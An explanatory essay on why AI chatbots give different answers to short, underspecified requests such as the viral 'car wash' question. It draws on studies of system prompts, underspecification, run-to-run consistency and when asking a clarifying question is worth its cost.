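# Why AI systems read the same simple request differently, and what casual tests can show about their abilities

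## Casual tests, and the question about the car wash

The car wash question is a one-line test of AI chatbots that spread across social media in February 2026. A Mastodon user who goes by Kevin typed "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" He tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The expected answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

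Many people form their view of AI systems from trials like this one. In a *casual test*, the tester asks one or a few questions and draws a conclusion from the answers, without having set a plan beforehand. Anyone can run one in a minute, and some reveal real faults. But casual tests also produce contradictory results, as the car wash question did many times.

### How the question spread

The post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 1,499 points and 943 comments. On 13 February Philippe Lacour, a French-speaking user of X, posted answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat, and added that the idea wasn't his own. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi*, an Italian news report, reproduces his post and describes users sharing screenshots in which most chatbots failed and Google's Gemini did best. An Instagram video about the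 question had over 2 million views, according to Naaz, a journalist at the Indian news site LiveMint. In the video Priyanka Mehta, who says she is a data analyst, asks three chatbots about a car wash 100 metres away. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended walking, while Claude, which Mehta named her favourite, recommended driving.

Claude had told Kevin to walk. It gave the same advice in LeBigData's French article *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini... cette simple question ridiculise les meilleures IA*. There, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Thinking answered "walk", while Gemini 3 Thinking and Grok Expert answered "drive", with some sarcasm. So someone who saw only the Instagram video would rank Claude above Gemini, and someone who read only LeBigData would rank them the other way round. The tests weren't exact repeats, though, because the testers used different model versions and distances, and the question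 as LeBigData prints it doesn't mention wanting to wash a car.

Embarrassing answers of this kind were already familiar. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) had examined the social function of "stupid AI answers" in public discussion of AI. The title lists three earlier examples.

People drew two opposite conclusions from the new one. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a sceptic who wrote "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test", and a defender of the systems who wrote "Stupid and unclear example." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind all these chatbots. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.)

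Sceptics said the answers showed that the systems cannot reason, or at least have no common sense. Punto Informatico suggests this might be because models learn from text, and nobody writes articles explaining that you have to take the car to the car wash. Others blamed the question. MotorBiscuit's *The Viral ‘Car Wash Test’ is Exposing a Hilarious Blind Spot* reports that ChatGPT answered "definitely walk" when asked about a car wash 40 metres away. The original wording, "I want to wash my car", may have left open who would do the washing. When asked instead with "I want to get my car washed", ChatGPT recommended driving.

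This evidence is weak support for either conclusion. MotorBiscuit reports only one answer to each wording, and repeating the first wording might also have produced a different answer. The same rewording failed in an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a paper that builds a larger set of test questions around this kind of mistake. Gemini and DeepSeek were asked about getting "my car washed" 50 metres from home, and both recommended walking. The sceptics have to explain why systems that supposedly cannot reason sometimes answer "drive", as Claude, Gemini and Grok all did.

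The question may become less useful as models learn it, but some models still seem to fail it. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models by an AI vendor, records 22 answers for walking and 12 for driving. One of the models that chose walking was GPT-5.4 Mini, which, judging by its version number, is newer than the GPT-5.2 of the February trials. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said that readers could no longer reproduce the failure at home because the question was on Reddit and the models had learned it, but these results suggest that this is too strong as a general claim.

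### Tokens, models and products

The text that a user gives to a model is the *prompt*. A developer can place further instructions before it, which the user usually doesn't see, and these make up the *system prompt*. A language model receives the two as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the computation again on the longer text. This goes on until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token t:

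P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Each factor depends on everything already in the sequence, including the part of the answer the model has just produced. MotorBiscuit's first reply from ChatGPT shows what this can look like. ChatGPT gave its verdict first, then listed reasons for walking (cold starts, fuel, the bother of parking again). Near the end, it said to "drive back only after the wash if needed", although the car would still be at home if the user had walked.

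A *model* is the trained network that turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities. ChatGPT and Copilot are *products* that combine one or more models with a system prompt, settings and often extra material such as search results or stored facts about the user. Casual testers mostly name only the product, which doesn't identify the model or settings they used. Chris Hay, an engineer and Distinguished Scientist at IBM, noted that ChatGPT offers several settings, from "instant" to one that thinks for longer, and said that the failures typically came from smaller models or from models with the thinking switched off. There are exceptions, since LeBigData got "walk" from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

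The effect isn't peculiar to car washes. UNU's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, a post from the United Nations University, describes giving GPT-5 the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11 inside Microsoft 365. The results differed with the mode that the author selected, under the same model name. (The solution is 0.79.)

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, came to the car wash question through InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during live interviews. InterviewMate answered "drive", while every model that Jo tried on its own answered "walk". Jo tested the layers of InterviewMate's system prompt in six combinations on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each combination 20 times with a distance of 100 metres.

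With no system prompt, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs. Telling it to act as an expert advisor left the count at 0. When Jo added facts about the user to that instruction, including that her car was in the driveway, the count rose to 6. When Jo instead added STAR, a framework from interview training that makes the model write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order, the count rose to 17. With both STAR and the facts it was 19, and adding background information raised it to 20.

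Jo explains the jump to 17 by the order of the text. Once the model has produced a Task line such as "Get your car to the car wash", every later token depends on that line. The individual answers fit this explanation but don't quite prove it. The car was the main subject of the Task line in all 17 successes, while the line was about the person in all 3 failures. But whatever led the model to one Task line could also have led it to the matching recommendation.

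*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the same framework on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR as the only instruction, the model recommended driving in 100 of 100 runs. When the framework was placed inside a production prompt, the fuller kind of system prompt that a working product uses, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs in one condition and 6 of 20 in another. So a few lines of system prompt can correct the answer, but adding more text around them can make it wrong again. A user who sees only the reply can't tell how the system prompt affected it.

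### Behaviour, capability and reliability

*Behaviour* is what a system does under particular conditions. *Capability* is what it can do under suitable conditions, and a claim about capability is incomplete without those conditions. *Reliability* is how consistently the system succeeds when it repeats the same task.

Jo's results show a difference between behaviour and ability within one model. With no system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in every run. But it answered correctly in 17 of 20 runs when the STAR headings made it write down the task first, so it would be false to say that it could not connect the car with the car wash. Jo also followed each failure with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and with no system prompt the model then corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that this question nearly gives the answer away. The STAR headings are better evidence because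 they contain nothing about cars.

The score of 17 out of 20 also shows that a capable system may be unreliable. A casual tester who saw only one of the other 3 runs would have reported a failure, even though the model and instructions were the same. A single correct answer can also mislead. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089 found that 11 models answered correctly once, but only 5 of those did so consistently over ten more runs.

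Consistently right answers don't establish how a model reached them. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put six phrasings of the question to seven models. Six models favoured walking on every phrasing. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on every phrasing, and on a casual test it would have seemed to be the one that understood. The paper then varied the distance and compared the results with a control question about a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict requirement would answer "drive" at both ten metres and ten kilometres. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking rose as the distance shrank, along a curve much like the one for the coffee shop. The errand did push every model some way towards driving, and for GPT-OSS-120B the combined effect of errand and distance at 100 metres favoured "drive".

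The follow-up to Jo's experiment had a similar result. In the condition where 6 of 20 answers correctly recommended driving, 7 answers mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, but only 2 answers did both. Another 5 mentioned the requirement but did not recommend driving, and 4 recommended driving without mentioning the requirement. The scoring checked for the requirement by matching phrases, so it may have missed some wordings. Even so, a tester who looked only for the word "drive" would have counted those 4 as full successes.

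### Casual tests and systematic evaluations

In a *systematic evaluation*, researchers state what they are measuring, use many questions or tasks, run each one repeatedly, score the results by fixed rules and report the uncertainty. A casual test usually omits most of these steps.

| | Casual test | Systematic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Often unstated, or as broad as "can it reason?" | A particular ability, stated beforehand |
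| Items | One or a few | Many, with some variety |
| Runs | Usually one per item | Several per item |
| Scoring | By eye, after reading the answer | A fixed rule for every answer |
| Uncertainty | Seldom mentioned | Reported with the result |

Many studies fall between the two columns. Jo's experiment has repeated runs, a scoring rule and a significance test, but only one item and one model, and Jo calls it a pilot study. It provides fairly strong evidence of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled this question in February 2026, but much weaker evidence of how well the model reasons about physical situations in general.

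Scoring the replies was also difficult, although the question has only two possible answers. Jo's first rule searched each reply for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any reply that discussed both options as ambiguous. Since the replies tended to discuss both, the *pass rate*, meaning the share of runs that satisfy the scoring rule, was 0% in every condition. The differences between the system prompts appeared only after Jo replaced the rule with 23 patterns for phrases that recommend one option or the other. A person reading the replies would not have made that mistake, but nobody else can check what standard that person applied, or whether it stayed the same from one chatbot to the next.

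The February trials leave open why answers to the same short request differ so much between systems, runs and wordings, and what we can infer from such an answer about a system's abilities.

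## What a short request leaves unsaid

Every request leaves something out. Someone who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe won't usually add that the soup should be safe to eat, and shouldn't have to. A request is *underspecified* when it omits something essential, so that several inconsistent responses would all be valid. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition for prompts. Each interpretation a request allows is a *reading*.

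Some researchers use "underspecification" more narrowly. *LHAW* (2026), a paper about long tasks for AI agents, uses it only for requests that lack information needed to complete the task, and treats ambiguity separately. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, along with sentences like "Don't spend too much", which is unambiguous but doesn't specify what to save. The wider sense suits casual tests better, because a tester who sees an odd answer can't immediately tell what kind of gap caused it.

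### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes a word or phrase is ambiguous. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could be about the football team or the baseball team. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses this question as an example of an undetermined reference.

A request can also omit a requirement that the answer has to meet. Yang and colleagues describe a developer who builds a trip adviser and doesn't tell the model whether to remind users about visas. A seven-day itinerary for China that never mentions visas satisfies this prompt, but a traveller who relies on it might be refused entry.

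Other requests leave out the purpose or the audience. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness would suit many people, but not someone with certain health conditions. Similarly, a good answer to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" depends on how much biology the user knows.

Finally, a request can rest on an unstated premise that the reader can infer. *The Model Says Walk* includes a question about whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 50 metres away to fill the tank. The question omits the fact that the car has to be at the station, but anyone who knows how people refuel cars can work it out. A request like this isn't strictly underspecified, because only one response is valid once the reader has supplied the premise.

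Ambiguous words seem to be uncommon in practice, although they are the textbook example of an unclear request. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, allowing more than one label per query. It labelled about 2% as ambiguous, 18% as incomplete and 76% as open-ended, meaning that they allowed many different detailed answers. The labels come from one model, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between 2% and 18% is large.

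Missing information is also harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its text, but not a fact that was left out. Testers can easily miss such a gap in their own prompts because they already know what they meant.

### Which kind of gap the car wash question has

People who blame the car wash question can point to real gaps in it. It doesn't say where the car is or who will wash it. People also normally ask "Should I walk or drive?" when they wonder whether taking the car is worth the trouble for a short trip. Asking it suggests that both options are possible, so a cooperative listener might look for a situation in which walking makes sense, such as the car already being at the car wash. On this view, the question is missing a requirement, and "walk" is a valid answer to one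 of its readings.

Some people do answer "walk". Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 10,000 people were asked the same question through Rapidata, a human feedback platform, and that 71.5% chose "drive" over "walk". Most people therefore recovered the unstated premise, but more than a quarter gave the answer that people mocked the chatbots for. Those who chose "walk" may not have read the question differently, since people also make careless mistakes in quick polls.

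The opposing argument also appeals to ordinary conversation. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, invokes the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how speakers and listeners expect each other to cooperate. If the user mentions no special circumstances, the listener should assume the usual ones, namely that the user is with the car, that the car works, and that the user wants it washed at the nearby car wash. On these assumptions, only "drive" is right.

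I find no such ordinary assumption that would rescue "walk".

The alternatives tend to conflict with the question. If the car were already at the car wash, for instance, the user couldn't drive it there, so choosing between walking and driving would only make sense for someone with a second car.

*The Model Says Walk* treats the need to have the car at the car wash as a hidden constraint, and tests such constraints by removing them. Someone going there to buy a gift card can walk, so the need for the car depends on the errand, not the place. The paper applies this test in 100 pairs of everyday scenarios, where a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", reverses the sensible choice. Human raters agreed strongly about these unstated constraints, choosing the option that respected the constraint in 96.5% of ratings when it applied and in 9.8% when the edit had removed it.

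That agreement is partly due to selection, because the researchers included a scenario only if at least four of its five raters gave the same answer. The car wash question might not have met this standard. If each rater had a 71.5% chance of choosing "drive", at least four of five would choose it only about 56% of the time.

On balance, the car wash question is best treated as having a recoverable premise, though the premise is less clear than the sceptics assume. Jo's experiment also counts against the idea that the model mainly lacked information, because telling it that the car was in the driveway corrected only a minority of its answers.

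### One request, several readings

Other requests have no single intended answer. Late in 2026 the journalist Lance Ulanoff gave several chatbots the prompt "Give me 1 question that nobody has ever asked you" and described the results in TechRadar's *I found one prompt that can make Gemini, ChatGPT, and Claude think*. The prompt leaves open what the question should be about and whether it should be profound or merely new. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude also couldn't verify that nobody had asked their question before.

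Gemini treated the prompt as a request for something wildly improbable. Its answer to one of Ulanoff's colleagues involved intelligent tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, and a religious schism over a fossilised Furby, a talking toy from the 1990s. When Ulanoff tried the prompt himself, the answer featured another Furby, falling 4,000 feet from a hot-air balloon, with an explanation that the aim was "hyperspecificity".

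ChatGPT took a grander approach. When Ulanoff had it answer its own question, it wrote a message sent back in time about how humanity survives. Claude answered its own question by describing the messages it gets from users, such as "Can you make this shorter". Mistral Vibe also wrote a question about itself, while Meta's Muse wrote one mostly about Ulanoff.

All of these are reasonable responses to the prompt, so the differences don't show that one chatbot is better than another. Ulanoff gave Gemini credit for creativity, but remarked that Muse's question had nothing to do with how chatbots work. The prompt hadn't asked for a question about how chatbots work, and the Furby questions weren't about that either. In a casual test, the tester may add a requirement like this only when judging the answers.

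### Separating the reading from the skill

The probability of an answer can be split up by reading:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(reading | request) × P(answer | reading, request)

The sum runs over all the readings, which must cover every case without overlapping. P(reading | request) is how often the system takes the request in a particular way, and P(answer | reading, request) is how likely it is to give the answer when it takes the request that way. The formula describes only the system's behavior, so a model that generates its answer token by token need not choose a reading in a separate step.

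Suppose that two systems both succeed 95% of the time on the reading the tester had in mind. One of them takes the request that way in 90% of runs and the other in 40%, and the tester counts every other reading as a failure. Their pass rates are then

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% and 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%.

The tester sees a gap of 47.5 percentage points between two systems with the same skill. The reverse mistake is possible too, because a system that always interprets the request as intended but succeeds only 38% of the time would also score 38%. The tester can't distinguish these two cases from the pass rate alone.

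When a question has only two possible answers, a system can also be right by luck. If the other readings lead to the expected answer half the time, the pass rates become 90.5% and 68%. This narrows the gap, although neither system's skill nor its choice of reading has changed.

One way to separate the two factors is to rewrite the request so that it has only the intended reading, then retest the systems. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle did this with questions from four widely used question-answering benchmarks. Their classifier, a language model, marked 15.9% to 53.4% of the questions as underspecified, depending on the benchmark. One question was about "the richest club in the championship" without specifying which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The benchmark's answer was Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

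Rewriting the marked questions from one benchmark, Natural Questions, raised GPT-4o's score from 37.0% to 57.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.8% to 50.0%. The score measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the benchmark's answer. Scores fell in only one of the eight comparisons, by 1.6 points. These gains are an upper bound, because the model that rewrote the questions could see the expected answers. The classifier was also right only 71% to 77% of the time on labelled test questions. Still, the results suggest that part of what looked like missing knowledge was a mismatch between the model's reading of a question and the intended one.

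Supplying the missing context can also change which system looks better. Malaviya and colleagues had people and models compare answers from three pairs of 2024 models, sometimes with invented background about the user. With this background, the judges tended to agree more, and the ranking within a pair could flip.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar instability in current AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The study ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six versions with something ambiguous or missing, for a total of 20,160 runs. Systems that did better with complete information did not always do better when information was missing.

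The effect depended on what was unclear. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When constraints were unclear, such as which files the agent could open, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because agents were scored on rules nobody had told them. Still, a user who looked only at the finished work would usually have missed these violations.

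### How often models meet requirements that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues measured how well models fill such gaps when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they drew up 20 plausible requirements. Some came from prompts found online. For others, GPT-4o suggested ways the task could go wrong or looked for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one of them considered it important.

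Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was left out. Either a short program or a language model checked each output against each requirement. The language models' verdicts agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time on average.

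The main comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. But leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

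Models reached the 98% standard for 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. For example, a trip adviser needs to warn about the weather only for some trips. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to follow common formats, whereas special cases are hard to predict. If so, a well-organised answer is poor evidence that a model has also dealt with the unusual part of a request.

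The guesses were also unstable. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. To study updates, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, all from 2024. Most changes between versions made little difference or improved the results, but 22.9% made them worse. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, the rate fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A casual tester could mistake such a change in the model's default for a loss of ability.

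Stating every requirement is only a partial solution, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. When Yang and colleagues searched for a subset of requirements worth stating, the average rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter.

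The study has limits beyond the age of its models. It covers only 60 requirements, in artificial prompts. Each requirement needed approval from just one of three reviewers, so some may matter to few users. Yang and colleagues are also mainly concerned with developers, whose prompts have to work many times. They consider the problem less serious for someone who needs only one satisfactory answer. A person testing a chatbot is more like the developer, because the conclusion is supposed to hold for more than one answer.

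### When ten answers agree

Getting the same interpretation from several runs of a request doesn't show that the request was clear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested models that write code and found that they often interpret an unclear request the same way from run to run.

One of their examples is a programming task that asks for the maximum value in a list that can contain whole numbers, decimals and text. The instructions don't specify which of these count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. This was a sensible response to the instructions, but every attempt failed because the task's tests accepted only the largest whole number.

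For the main experiment, Richter and Papadakis used 378 short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP. Each task had three altered versions, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, all released in 2025, wrote programs for each version. The researchers ran these programs on the benchmark's test inputs and treated two programs as the same interpretation if their outputs matched on every input.

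Across ten samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks produced programs that behaved identically on the tests, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse*. With 25 samples, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%. In these cases, P(reading | request) was close to 1 for a single reading, even though the request allowed others. So agreement between runs doesn't show that a request was clear.

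Agreement between runs does not show that the system chose the reading the user wanted. In 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all the programs agreed and all failed the original tests, compared with roughly a tenth of the unaltered tasks. Some of these programs may have been valid responses to the altered text, because the tests check for what the original author intended. But a user with that intention would still have received the wrong program, with no disagreement between runs to warn them.

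Disagreement is still informative when it occurs, because the altered tasks produced more varied programs on average than the originals. More samples also help, but the number needed rises quickly. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 samples per task to be 95% confident that the chance of an unseen interpretation is below 1%. The size of the problem also depends on the request. Altering the descriptions did much less harm in two other benchmarks, where the tasks include example inputs and outputs that partly make up for the missing information.

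The researchers also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking raised GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 percentage points below its result on the original tasks. For 23.0% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking because all its programs agreed.

Even when its runs agree, a system could say in its answer that the request left something out, but this seems to be uncommon. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested AI agents that research a question and write up the results, and every agent most often answered underspecified questions without acknowledging that anything was missing. When the agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and seldom asked the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous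 question when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification when they are simply answering. Asking every time would also have a drawback. Chris Hay of IBM said of chatbots that question the user, "That would get annoying really quickly."

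## How a system settles on one reading

When a chatbot answers a request without asking about what was left out, the way it handles each missing detail is its *default*. Nobody writes most defaults down. They build up in layers, from the text a model first learned from to the settings of the product a person opens, and differences between two systems can arise at any layer.

### Training text and preferences

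During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, so it becomes likely to continue a passage in common ways. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The request didn't say what to compare time with, yet 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Writers have compared time to a river for centuries, so this default most likely comes from pretraining, though the study didn't trace its source.

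A common reading can also be wrong. IBM describes another viral test, by Phil Nguyen, who makes videos teasing chatbots. He told ChatGPT that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how he could drink from it. The cup is upside down, but ChatGPT concluded that it was a novelty cup or a gag gift. People normally use "top" for the end of a cup they drink from, and on that reading the cup is useless.

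On balance, pretraining probably makes systems more alike, because developers collect much of the same public text. But they stop collecting at different dates, so one model's training data may include a viral question that another's doesn't.

Developers then train the model on preferences. People or other models compare answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This can affect how long an answer is, whether it offers one option or several, and how readily the system guesses. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), who tested in-car assistants in *CAR-bench*, suggest that such training favours guessing, because reviewers reward a plausible, complete answer and may not notice what it skipped. They offer this to explain their results and didn't test it.

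There is firmer evidence that further training can shift a default. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, had models talk to a simulated user who began with a vague request, then pick the intended task from 15 candidates. They trained one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a reward for ranking the right task highly after a short conversation. After training, the model was confident and wrong in 18.8% of conversations, down from 53.0%. Its share of correct picks rose much less, from 15.2% to 23.6%, so training mainly made the model less sure of its wrong guesses.

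Models also differed in how many turns of conversation they had before starting the task. GPT-5.4 started after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, the Claude and Gemini models after 3.7 to 5.9, and Qwen3.5-9B after 6.4 to 8.5. The order of the models hardly changed between shopping, professional work and coding. This suggests that each model has its own tendency, although the comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

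### The developers' written rules

Developers also publish rules on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), in the edition of 27 October 2025, warns against misreadings such as deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy", for instance, may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal, while writing an essay on happiness would be too liberal.

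The documents differ more in method. OpenAI's rule starts from the possible damage, and says the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out the rules itself.

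Neither approach sets a definite threshold for asking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier edition. That sentence doesn't define "when appropriate", so two developers could adopt it and build systems that ask at very different rates. The documents also record what a developer intends, which training may achieve only in part, so they are weak evidence about why ChatGPT and Claude gave different answers to a particular question.

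### System prompts, memory and the choice of model

Anthropic calls the businesses that write system prompts "operators" and lists them alongside itself and end users as the parties Claude has to serve. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the "chain of command", for deciding whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

A system prompt can shift an AI system's answer, as in Jo's experiment, and it can also change which answer is correct. In CAR-bench, the system prompt requires the assistant to resolve an ambiguity from the information available in the car, if it can, before asking the driver. A clarifying question that would be sensible in an ordinary chat therefore counts as an error when the car already holds the answer.

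Stored information about the user can fill a gap in the same way. In a CAR-bench example from Kirmayr and colleagues, a driver asks, "Can you open the sunroof?" without saying how far, but has a saved preference for 50%. The assistant checks the sunroof and the weather, finds that it is raining at −9 °C, and asks whether the driver still wants it open. After the driver confirms, the assistant opens it to 100% because it never looked up the preference. Opening it fully might have been fine for a driver with no saved preference. Two people can type the same words into the same product and need different answers, and a pair of screenshots won't show that.

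This kind of memory is separate from what the model learned in training. Marina Danilevsky of IBM points out that correcting a chatbot doesn't retrain it. A product can save the correction and show it to the model later, but the default stays the same for everyone else.

Finally, the product may choose which model answers and how long it thinks, as ChatGPT does on its "auto" setting. Choosing a quick model can save time and money. In CAR-bench, GPT-5 with thinking on took 22.7 seconds per call and cost about five times as much per task as Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off, which took 1.1 seconds per call.

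More thinking doesn't necessarily make a system's reading more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 34% of CAR-bench's ambiguous tasks at least once in three attempts with thinking off, and 52% with thinking on. But the share it solved on all three attempts was 22% in both settings. Somebody who tried each setting once would probably prefer the thinking version, and would be right that it does better on average, but a single try can't show how consistent it is.

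### When a question is worth its cost

Whether a system should guess or ask depends on what each would cost the user. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess matches the intended reading, W the cost of acting on a wrong one, and Q the cost of a question. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking costs Q, so the system should ask when

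(1 − p) × W > Q.

Suppose answering a clarifying question takes the user 10 seconds. A system asked for a word meaning "happy" is 80% confident that the user wants a short list, and correcting a wrong guess would take 15 seconds. Guessing would lose the user an average of 0.2 × 15 = 3 seconds, which is less than the time a question takes, so the system should answer without asking. If the system is instead asked to clean up a desktop, it might be 95% confident about which files the user can spare, but recovering wrongly deleted files could take an hour. Guessing would then lose an average of 0.05 × 3,600 = 180 seconds, so the system should ask, even though it is more confident than it was about the word request.

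In the car wash question, someone who walks by mistake might lose two minutes. If a system is 95% sure that "drive" is right, guessing would lose the person 6 seconds on average and asking would take 10, so the system can reasonably answer without asking. On these numbers, the chatbots' mistake was guessing "walk", and having them ask more often would be a poor general remedy.

Asking a question doesn't always make clear what the user meant. If a question prevents only a share r of the wrong guesses, the condition becomes r × (1 − p) × W > Q. With the desktop, a badly chosen question that prevented only one error in twenty would save 9 seconds and take 10. A system also has quicker options than asking. It can look up the answer, as the in-car assistant should have done, or state its assumption and carry on, which lowers W if the user can catch a mistake before it does harm.

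### How well systems make the choice

CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, contains 50 tasks in which something is ambiguous or missing. One language model acts as the assistant and another plays the driver. The assistant has 58 tools, for example to set a route or read the weather, and must follow 19 rules. It fails if it acts too early and leaves the car in the wrong state, or if it asks the driver about something it could have found out itself. Each assistant attempts every task three times.

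| Model | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved on all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 46% |

The first three rows come from the paper, and the last comes from a later leaderboard, where no model reached 50% in the right-hand column. So the systems could usually handle an ambiguous request acceptably, but they often failed to repeat that success.

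Premature action accounted for about 90% of the GPT-5 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues examined on these tasks. Sometimes GPT-5 acted on its best guess, and sometimes it asked the driver before checking the car's own information, so the problem was not simply that it asked too little. Over five attempts, the simulated driver was the sole cause of failure on 4 of the 50 tasks, which lowered the share solved every time by 8 percentage points.

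*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), an entry to a later CAR-bench challenge, added checks around a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. With these checks, the model solved eight of ten ambiguous tasks at least once and four on all three attempts. Ten tasks are too few to compare the two models properly, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away. The checks removed some mistakes but didn't make the three attempts more alike, because the model still wrote a different draft each time.

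Dai and colleagues tested whether a system could work out what a user wanted to buy, but not whether it could carry out the purchase. Their simulated user might start with "I need something to keep him busy" when the intended purchase was a toy excavator. The system could ask questions for up to 15 turns, and then had to rank the excavator above 14 similar products. Picking at random would succeed 6.7% of the time.

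Across 14 models, the average success rate for the vaguest requests was 22.0% in shopping, 27.6% in professional work and 32.2% in coding. People reached 48.0% in what the paper's summary describes as the same setting, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the human study used only five shopping products and the simulated user started with a more concrete request. On those five products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%.

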